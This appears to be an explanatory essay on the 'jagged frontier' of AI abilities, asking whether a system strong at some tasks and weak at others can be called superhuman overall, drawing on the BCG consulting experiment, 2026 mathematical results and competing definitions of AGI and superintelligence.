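# Whether an AI System with Uneven Abilities Can Be Called Superhuman Overall

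## What uneven AI ability is and why it complicates the word "superhuman"

The jagged frontier is the irregular boundary between the tasks that an AI system does well and the tasks that it fails. The boundary does not match how hard people find the tasks, so a system may solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations and then fail at something most office workers can do. Researchers use the phrase mostly for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text and can attempt almost any task that someone can put into words.

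Uneven abilities make it hard to say whether an AI system is "superhuman". The word is clear enough when applied to one task, meaning that a system does the task better than the best people. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century, and chess programs have beaten world champions since the 1990s, yet nobody concluded that either surpassed humanity. The much larger, disputed claim is that a system is superhuman overall. A calculator doesn't qualify because it does only one thing. A language model does thousands of things, some better than any living person and some worse than most, and it is far from obvious whether that mix makes it superhuman overall.

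### The experiment behind the phrase

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" dates from a September 2023 working paper on an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. *Organization Science* published the final version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The experiment tested GPT-4, the most capable model available in the spring of 2023, so its figures are of little use for judging current systems, but the pattern it found has persisted.

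In the experiment, 758 consultants first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts. They also randomly split the consultants between two kinds of work. One group of 385 invented a shoe for a neglected market, working through 18 subtasks from brainstorming to writing a press release. The other 373 worked on a strategy case, advising a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most room to grow.

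Pretests had shown the researchers whether each job was within GPT-4's abilities. GPT-4 did the shoe work well from plain instructions. The researchers designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would not do it well from such instructions. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the accompanying interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
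| Shoe project: average grade (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: subtasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last subtask | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence and persuasiveness (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, consultants with AI were about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. On the brand case, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower among AI users. (The paper's abstract gives this as "19%", but relative to the control group's success rate the drop is closer to a quarter.) AI users also finished sooner and wrote more convincing reports. Graders who did not know the right answer preferred the AI-assisted recommendations even among the wrong ones. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*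 (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, reports that GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and that the consultants tended to adopt its wrong conclusion. The course seems to have reduced correctness further, although the difference between the two AI groups is statistically weak.

The experiment used a single brand case, designed to trip GPT-4. It therefore shows that an ordinary consultant's job includes tasks outside the frontier and that experienced people do not spot them, but it cannot show how common those tasks are. It also measured people using AI, so a wrong recommendation reflects both the model's error and the person's readiness to accept it. Later writers used the phrase for what an AI system can do by itself, and that is now its usual meaning.

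### An older paradox and a newer label

People noticed long before chatbots that the tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for humans. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. It is a simpler idea than the jagged frontier because it predicts that machines will be strong in abstract reasoning and weak in perception and movement. The consultants had no such rule. Both of their tasks were desk work with text and numbers, and the researchers had designed them to be about equally complex, yet GPT-4 improved the consultants' performance on one and worsened it on the other.

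In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the term "jagged intelligence" on X to describe models that could solve complex mathematical problems but also got "very dumb problems" wrong. His example was a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who co-wrote the consulting study, replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before, according to *Phrase*, O'Toole's (2026) note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

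Mollick then applied "jagged" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, and much of the argument about whether it exists is about which definition to use. In an April 2025 passage quoted by Willison (2025), Mollick described the leading models as "Jagged AGI" because they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, yet unreliable enough that it often took a human expert to know where to trust them. He returned to the label in November 2026 in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), setting the bar at matching most human experts on most intellectual work that can be done on a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. Even with these exclusions, he judged Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. He found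 that the remaining gaps were no longer simple errors and were harder to describe.

### The peaks of 2026

Mathematics is where AI's record now stands highest, and four results from 2026 give an idea of the height.

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model was internal and not available to the public, as Quanta Magazine notes in *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

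Two months later, in July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found using the company's model Fable 5. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn *n* complex numbers into *n* others using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches space around each point, and wherever the determinant is not zero, another map reverses the original nearby. According to *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, the conjecture says that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then a single polynomial map reverses the original everywhere. Alpöge's counterexample shows that this is false in three dimensions. *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, in Monash Lens, calls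 his announcement very casual. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program.

Alpöge, working with Claude, then released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about the zeta function, the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + … extended to complex values of *s*. It states that every zero of this function, apart from the known ones at the negative even numbers, has real part ½. The position of the zeros determines how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification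 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent checkers had accepted the proof, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis.

Few people expected this. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof would come in 2050. Even after OpenAI solved another Millennium problem in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that one more would be solved by the end of the year.

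The invariant subspace problem followed on 2 December. It concerns Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space in which lengths and angles are still defined. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on such a space (complex and separable, in the standard version) maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself. An internal Claude model showed that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument. The formal proof then passed three checkers in an outside audit, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

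The word "superhuman" is therefore hard to reject for the task of settling famous open problems, though people deserve some of the credit. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, prompted the question that led to the Jacobian counterexample. Human mathematicians also may not have been far behind on the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reports that a rival 900-page draft, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, was still under examination in late November.

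These results contrast with a failure of taste. When Mollick had Fable 5.2 turn a notoriously hard 1941 literature course into an enjoyable website, the first version was accurate but joyless. Most teachers would have noticed the problem, but the model did not until he complained. Two of the four mathematical results came from internal models, while the website came from a public one, so comparing them all could suggest a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no single system has. But the Jacobian counterexample came from Fable 5, a close relative of the model that made the website, so mixing systems does not fully explain the contrast.

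### Why the answer matters

How the word "superhuman" is used matters because much of the worry about advanced AI rests on the idea that a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Both terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and a decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power great enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The reasoning is that people came to dominate the other animals through intelligence, so a more intelligent AI could come to dominate people.

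Arguments of this kind often treat "superhuman" as a single property that a system either has or lacks. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence can support this, because an intellect far ahead of humans in virtually all domains is also far ahead in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Surpassing every mathematician is not enough to meet that definition. A writer who calls a system superhuman for its mathematics, then applies a conclusion about superintelligence to it, still needs evidence of its abilities in other domains.

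The Riemann hypothesis illustrates the gap. Bostrom's book imagines an AI that is asked to settle the hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. In 2026 the proof came before any AI had such power over matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, nonetheless called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams takes seriously both the possibility that the proof means superintelligence is close and the possibility that the intelligence it requires does not reach far beyond mathematics and coding. In the second case, models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

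Which of these readings is right depends on whether abilities tend to occur together. They do in people, so it is reasonable to expect a brilliant mathematician to be able to follow a contract. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that this inference fails for AI, where skill at one problem is a poor guide to skill at a similar one. If Mitchell is right, an AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence about its other abilities. If AI abilities are more closely linked than that, Yudkowsky's alarm is reasonable even though nobody has yet seen the other abilities.

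Unevenness alone does not refute the claim that a system is superhuman overall. A system can be far better than people at some things and only slightly better at others, and its abilities will still be uneven. *The Shape of AI*, in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a picture by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which AI's frontier keeps growing while the human one stays roughly fixed, until AI exceeds humans even where it is weakest. Mollick doubts that progress will be so smooth, since some gaps, such as the lack of lasting memory, might be hard to close. Some gaps may also make no difference to a system's power, as an AI with no taste in websites may still be a dangerous opponent.

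Judging an uneven system therefore takes several steps, and their order matters. Evaluators have to settle what the claim means before they can choose the tasks and the people to test the system against. They then look for failures that good averages hide, decide whether and how to combine the scores, and find the weak step in the system's work that limits its performance on whole jobs. Finally, they ask whether that weakness would last and whether it would keep an otherwise superior system from gaining a decisive advantage over human opponents.

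## Deciding what "superhuman overall" is supposed to mean

Calling an AI system superhuman overall can mean at least four things. The strictest claim is that the system beats the best people at every task. A looser claim is that it beats them at virtually every task. A third is that it is better on average, with strengths that outweigh its weaknesses. A fourth is that it is better at the tasks that matter for a stated purpose, such as running a company or breaking into computer networks, regardless of how it performs on other tasks.

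An invented system shows how far apart these claims are. Suppose that six tests, each marked out of 100, cover everything anyone cares about. The system takes all six, and so does the best person at each. (The "best person" is therefore up to six people. Whom to compare with is a separate choice.)

| Test | System | Best person |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 95 | 65 |
| Writing software | 90 | 70 |
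| Finding security flaws | 90 | 70 |
| Diagnosing illness from case notes | 90 | 80 |
| Telling good writing from bad | 75 | 80 |
| Running a project for several months | 40 | 85 |
| Average | 80 | 75 |

Whether this system is superhuman overall depends entirely on the claim.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Better at every task | No, it is behind on two |
| Better at virtually all tasks | No, a third of the tasks are exceptions |
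| Better on average | Yes, by 80 to 75 |
| Better at the tasks that matter for hacking (software, security flaws) | Yes, by 20 points on both |
| Better at the tasks that matter for running a publishing house (writing, long projects) | No, it is behind on both |

Whether the system's average is higher than the human one depends on how the tasks are weighted. If the long project counts twice, the system's average falls to about 74 and the human average rises to about 76.

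A system can also pass on the "virtually all" reading and fail on the average. Suppose it scores one point higher than people on 19 of 20 tests and 40 points lower on the last. It wins 95% of the tests, but its average is about a point below theirs. Counting wins ignores their size, while averaging lets one large loss outweigh many small wins. Only a system that is better at every task passes on all four readings, whatever the weights and the purpose.

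### The definitions people use

The claim about every task is the oldest of the four in this debate. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote the passage in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Good reasons that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine would design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Oddly, his definition is broader than this argument requires. The machine only has to be better than people at designing machines, so the argument would work just as well for a system that was very bad at poetry.

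The strict version is still used, sometimes under a milder name. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a sample definition under which AGI is reached when an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Most people use "AGI" to mean something far more modest.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence replaced "all" with "virtually all domains of interest". A system can therefore qualify despite a few failures, and despite failures in domains that interest nobody. But it has to exceed people *greatly*, so a narrow lead everywhere wouldn't be enough.

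*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, tries to turn such phrases into a scale by rating systems on performance and generality. Performance compares a system with people. An Emerging system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an Expert system the 90th, and an Exceptional system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everybody. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level, and it is either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. A general system at the Superhuman level is an artificial superintelligence. It needs abilities such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but physical tasks are optional.

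A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some others. In September 2023 this put ChatGPT at Emerging, although Morris and colleagues judged it already Competent at short essays and simple coding. They recommended that developers publish each model's full mix of levels.

Morris and colleagues decline to say what percentage of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high, but probably not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. The threshold matters a great deal for jagged systems. If four tasks out of six were enough, the invented system would count as a superintelligence even though it can't run a project, but it would fall far short of a 90% threshold.

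The same paper also contains a much harsher rule, under which an evaluator can show that a system has *not* reached a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. Morris and colleagues reconcile the two rules by supposing that once a system has passed a broad and growing set of tests, any remaining failures would be too specialised or unusual to matter. That assumption is fair for a person who has passed many exams but much less safe for a system with a jagged frontier, whose next failure may be on ordinary desk work, as happened with GPT-4 in the Boston Consulting Group experiment.

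Another objection is that two levels of generality, "narrow" and "general", are too few. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel made this criticism and proposed five levels, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), treats generality as one of several properties that regulators should track. Five levels describe the invented system better than two, but someone still has to decide which level counts as "overall".

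A more recent DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), keeps "virtually all" but compares the AI with a much stronger group of humans. Under its definition, a superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and be perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem.

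Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, on which a system is superintelligent if it does about as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping. This would be a good test for remaining weaknesses, since people can contribute wherever they are still better. They rejected it because it is harder to meet and could lead readers to conclude that people would be obsolete. They also suggest that a system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, without surpassing them at any, is arguably a form of superintelligence too. No one is an expert in everything, so breadth alone would put such a system ahead of any individual.

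These definitions rest on a formal version of the claim about averages. The Legg–Hutter score, named after two of the paper's authors, is a system's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simple ones (those that a short program can specify). Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and its weights don't depend on what people find useful. Genewein and colleagues use it as an idealised yardstick rather than a test. They add that real systems may well have jagged profiles relative to people, even though the score itself is continuous.

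A definition tied to a purpose avoids having to weigh every ability against every other. OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so skill at comforting the bereaved counts only to the extent that people pay for it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes abandoning generality altogether. It argues that people aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is brilliant at chess by human standards but poor by those of an ordinary computer. It proposes aiming instead for a system that can *learn* to exceed people at anything important they do, and can also fill gaps in what people can do.

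Under that definition, the invented system's score of 40 for running projects might not matter, provided it could learn the job quickly. This improves on judging a system by what it can already do when tested. But Goldfeder and colleagues fault OpenAI's definition because evaluators would have to check systems against an ever-growing set of tasks, and "anything important" has the same problem, since someone has to list the important tasks.

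### What the November 2026 forecast predicts

Forecasters have to choose a threshold, because otherwise nobody could tell whether they were right. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used two in the predictions it published on 10 November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, a "superhuman AI researcher", which concerns only research, as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The second, a "top-expert-dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

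All the forecasters now expect the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

The forecasters changed their minds most in response to an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculate from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

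This evidence bears much more directly on research than on "virtually all tasks". To get from one to the other, the forecasters' model has to translate ability at AI research into general ability, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls this translation "very rough". It might fail for a jagged system, which could transform the work of an AI laboratory and still be worse than a good negotiator at negotiating. The forecasters could reply that a superhuman researcher would soon find ways to fix such gaps, but this prediction doesn't make the two thresholds the same.

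The 2025 document also gives an unusually precise definition of superintelligence. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the system must outperform the best humans by twice the margin by which they outperform the median professional. If a median professional scores 50 on some task and the best person scores 80, a superintelligence needs 140, so a test marked out of 100 could not show that a system qualifies.

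Specifying the size of the lead still leaves "virtually" undefined. The group also uses the word in its definition of AGI, which has to be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader commented on the AI Futures Project site that this definition is useless until someone specifies "virtually", and compared it to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, where 99% is much harder to reach than 98%. "Useless" is too strong, because a system that matches the experts at only half of all tasks clearly fails the definition. But if the last few weaknesses are the hardest to remove, as the comparison suggests, a small change in the threshold could move the date of arrival by years.

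The phrase also appears in official planning. In one trajectory from the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and has significant advantages in certain domains. The scenario therefore includes uneven strength, but readers must again decide how wide the gaps can be.

### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, thinks "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium, he attacks the picture of intelligence as a ladder with small animals below people and future machines above them. If there were such a ladder, he argues, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on it, but there is no scientific evidence for any such ranking. Squirrels can also do something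 no human can, which is remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns.

Kelly makes a second claim that is easy to confuse with this one. He predicts that no single AI will ever be better than people at everything they do, because any design involves trade-offs. He notes that machines as a group beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at all three. The prediction may be right, but it only makes sense if "better at everything" means something, so Kelly can't also hold that every comparison between a mind and humanity is meaningless.

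In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the Princeton CITP blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten argues that however many dimensions intelligence has, an AI could be more intelligent than people by surpassing them in every one. He gives the example of playing center field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league center fielder is vastly better at it than Felten because they are better at every one of those skills.

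The relation that Felten describes is dominance, which means being at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. It has a very useful property. Write the system's scores as *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ and the human scores as *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ. If no *s*ᵢ is below its *h*ᵢ and at least one is above, then the weighted sum of the differences,

*w*₁(*s*₁ − *h*₁) + … + *w*ₙ(*s*ₙ − *h*ₙ),

is positive for any positive weights *w*. People who disagree completely about which abilities matter still have to agree on the winner. Felten has therefore shown that Kelly's argument doesn't go through, because the claim can be true and meaningful without any single scale of intelligence.

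He hasn't shown that dominance will help with real systems, since a single weakness rules it out. Suppose the invented system improved until it was ahead on five of its six tests and one point behind on the sixth. It still wouldn't dominate the best people, and anyone who put nearly all the weight on the sixth test could rank it below them.

Longer lists of tasks make dominance harder to achieve. If a system had a 99% chance of being ahead on each task, and the tasks were independent, it would have about a 37% chance of being ahead on all of 100 tasks and less than a 1% chance on all of 500. Real abilities aren't independent, so these numbers exaggerate the effect, but every added task still adds a chance to lose. Splitting "mathematics" into proving theorems, checking proofs and teaching fractions to nine-year-olds also lengthens the list. A commenter on Felten's post similarly complained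 that everyone knows what skills a center fielder needs, but nobody has an equally good list for intelligence.

Dominance is also too strict a standard for comparing people with machines. People don't dominate a pocket calculator, since it is better at arithmetic, so requiring dominance leads to the absurd conclusion that humans aren't more capable overall than a calculator. Felten expected a long period in which machines are better at some aspects of intelligence and people at others, with machines overtaking people gradually, one dimension after another. Dominance can't be used to decide which is more capable overall during that period, which is when people argue about the word "superhuman".

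### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the most developed version of Kelly's worry. They criticize the "linear model", which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. On this model, AI progresses from narrow AI, which is below people on the scale, to AGI, which is level with them, and then to superintelligence. A forecast that intelligence will grow exponentially presupposes the linear model, because there has to be a single quantity that grows, although the model itself doesn't specify how fast AI develops.

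They have three complaints about using "human level" as a mark on this scale. The first is that the standard shifts. Chess, for example, stopped being seen as a pinnacle of intellect once computers mastered it. The second is that the standard is vague. Someone could list every type of cognitive task, give each a weight, test a system on all of them and score its intelligence at 3.56, but there will always be another way of scoring that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. The third is that the standard is arguably unprincipled, since it treats what our species happens to be good at as the measure of intelligence in general. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, and people have plenty of weaknesses, including a tiny working memory and slow arithmetic.

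These complaints would be much weaker if one underlying ability drove performance on every kind of task, because the right weights would then be the ones that best measured that ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such an ability exists. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, but there is little reason to think it uses the same ability as solving word puzzles. IQ scores may correlate with broader abilities in humans, but that correlation may not hold for AI systems. Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests, but that alone doesn't show that they are at human level generally.

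Instead of the scale, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Because there are very many of both and no correct way to count or weigh them, generality comes in degrees along a huge number of dimensions. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". "Strange" means only that a mind works and behaves differently from ours, which isn't a defect. An octopus is strange to some extent, and an AI is much more so.

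Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026), which distinguishes AGI from what she calls savant systems, which are superhuman in some respects and fall well short of ordinary adults in others. Schneider groups savant systems and superintelligences together as "hyperintelligent" AI. She counts today's chatbots as savants, and points out that engineers would have to dumb them down to make them behave like a normal person on ordinary tasks. She warns that anyone who waits for a humanlike AI as the sign that superintelligence is next might be caught off guard, because the humanlike stage may never come. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the category but object to the word "savant", which many autistic people associate with an offensive stereotype.

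The invented system is plainly a savant system. Based on the evidence from 2026, the models that settle famous conjectures but build dull websites are too. But the label describes a mix of abilities without weighing the strengths against the weaknesses, so it doesn't establish whether a system surpasses people overall.

The most practical part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is about errors that people wouldn't make. Researchers have long known that an image classifier can confidently mislabel a photograph after changes too slight for a person to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel favor the explanation from a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. On this account, the program is using real information, but not the way a person would. Critics took the errors as proof that the programs understand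 nothing, but people fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude from this that they lack general intelligence.

A bizarre failure at one or a few tasks therefore doesn't show that a system lacks great general intelligence, and an excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that it has it. This rules out some popular arguments on both sides, including any that infer superintelligence directly from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It also conflicts with the stricter rule in *Levels of AGI*, under which a system doesn't qualify for a level if it fails at things people can typically do.

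Whether one weakness refutes the claim that a system is "superhuman overall" depends on what the claim means. If it means the system is better than people at every task, a single task at which people remain better refutes it, however strange the system's intelligence. If it means better at virtually all tasks, or better on average, a single weakness is little evidence against it by itself. If it means better for a particular purpose, the weakness matters only if that purpose involves the task.

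Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI is built differently from the brain, and that a general superintelligence is therefore much less likely than a savant one. Their argument supports this prediction less well. A different design is a reason to expect different mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that people keep an advantage. A calculator is built nothing like a brain, and it is better than people at every kind of arithmetic.

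### Clear cases without exact weights

A verdict about a mixed profile can be more than an opinion even if every weighting is somewhat arbitrary. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men are definitely bald. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept a clear case when they say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". Nearly all reasonable weightings could likewise put some future system ahead of people.

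It is therefore useful to ask how much the weights would have to change to reverse the verdict. This assumes that a point on one test is worth a point on another, which is also open to dispute. For the invented system, a small change would be enough. With equal weights, the long project makes up a sixth of the total. If it made up more than a quarter, and the other five tests shared the rest equally, people would be ahead. A sensible person could easily give a quarter of the weight to carrying out long projects, so there is no clear verdict on average performance.

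Now suppose that the developers raise the system's score for projects from 40 to 80, still five points short of the best person. The system remains behind on two of the six tests, so it neither dominates people nor beats them at virtually all tasks. But it leads by at least ten points on each of the other four, so people could come out ahead on average only if the two weak tests together carried more than two-thirds of the total weight, however the rest was divided. Someone who runs a publishing house, for example, might have a reason to weight them that heavily. That would be an odd way to measure general ability, though, so it becomes reasonable to call the system "better on average".

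Keep the Future Human, an essay on AI policy, takes a similar view. It grants that people differ too much for there to be one "human level" and that AI would be far above people in some abilities and well below them in others. It still considers it crucial to be able to talk about types and levels of AI. This seems right, as long as the speaker says which meaning of "superhuman overall" they are using. Kelly's argument and the case against linear models rule out a single correct score, but not rough judgements that hold under any sensible weighting of the abilities.

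### Judging by the best or the worst

In practice, people rarely choose a reading this deliberately. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this explains much of their outlook. Every model so far makes basic mistakes at something, so people who focus on the worst performance see slow progress, while those who focus on the best see continued improvement. Coey finds that this choice of focus is closely tied to optimism or pessimism about AI's abilities, although it doesn't have to be. A pessimist could argue that even the best performances won't change much.

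Either habit can be right, depending on the purpose. The best performance matters more when one success is enough and results are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof or a new material. The worst matters more when a single failure could be catastrophic, as in Coey's example of a chatbot that triggers psychosis in a user. Both matter for self-driving cars, since superhuman sensing improves safety, and so does avoiding mistakes that no human driver would make.

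Judging a system by its worst ability is cautious when deciding whether to trust it with a dangerous job. Coey argues that it is nearly the opposite when deciding how powerful AI has become. The more jagged a system is, the further its average and its peaks will be above human level by the time its weakest ability catches up. Anyone who waits for the invented system to run a project as well as the best person will have ignored that it was already 20 points better at finding security flaws.

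## Choosing the tasks and the people to compare with

To judge whether an uneven system is superhuman overall, evaluators start with its capability profile, the list of its scores on each ability or task. They shape this profile before testing by choosing which abilities or tasks to include and which people to compare the system with. Different choices can make the same system look even or uneven, and better or worse than people.

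### Three kinds of task list

Evaluators can list cognitive abilities, practical skills or the uses that people actually make of AI. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare the three. (Their paper comes from Google DeepMind and shares its lead author with *Levels of AGI*.)

A list of cognitive abilities takes headings such as reasoning, memory and knowledge of the world from the psychology of human intelligence. The main theories have ten to twenty headings, few enough to show on one page. Such lists also suit debates about AGI. For example, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues define AGI by ten abilities. Because these lists are based on human abilities, they can overlook skills that only machines have. A high score for memory also may not mean that a model will do well at jobs that need memory.

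Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, turn this approach into a testing plan. They propose eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of these ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but accept that researchers have yet to show this. They also find large gaps in existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

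A profile can list an ability that the test questions barely measure. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates a set of test questions on how much they demand each of eight abilities. Every question needed some language ability, but 97% needed it only at the two lowest levels, and no question reached level 5 on any ability. A perfect score on such questions is therefore poor evidence of outstanding language skill.

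A list of practical skills, such as writing, coding or mathematics, is easier to use when deciding whether to give a system a particular job, and many existing tests already measure such skills. But full lists are long, and any shorter selection is partly arbitrary. The US occupational database O\*NET has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart ESCO has about 14,000 skills. The skills that matter also differ between cultures and change over time, and AI itself may speed up the change.

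The third kind of list, which Morris and colleagues call "deployed impacts", records what people and companies use AI for. It helps governments see which work is changing, but it shows changes only after they have happened, and the value of each task shifts as AI spreads.

Knowing how often people do each task can correct a misleading average. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that tests often weight every domain equally, whereas users encounter domains in proportion to their share of the space of possible tasks. A user's question is more likely to land in a wide gap in the model's knowledge than a narrow one, just as someone who turns up at a bus stop at random is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one. In the simplest version of the paper's mathematics, the average error that users encounter (measured as a variance) is twice what an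 evenly weighted test suggests.

The right list of tasks depends on the claim. Ten cognitive abilities are too few for judging whether a system is better at virtually every task, because one exception is 10% of the list. ESCO's list of skills is long enough, although a system that was ahead on 95% of them would still have 700 weaknesses. For a claim about a particular purpose, such as running a company, the list needs only the skills that purpose requires. Lists of what people actually use a system for are probably the worst guide to whether it is superhuman overall, because people soon stop giving it the work it does badly, and its weaknesses then disappear from the list.

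### Splitting and merging categories

How finely the task list is divided matters as much as what kind of list it is. The invented system from the previous section leads the best people by 30 points at proving theorems and trails them by 45 at running a project for several months. Suppose an evaluator merges its six tests into "engineering" (writing software, finding security flaws and running projects) and "knowledge work" (the other three). The system now trails by about 2 points at engineering and leads by about 12 at knowledge work. Its abilities look nearly even, and a reader who saw only these two scores wouldn't know that it can't run a long project.

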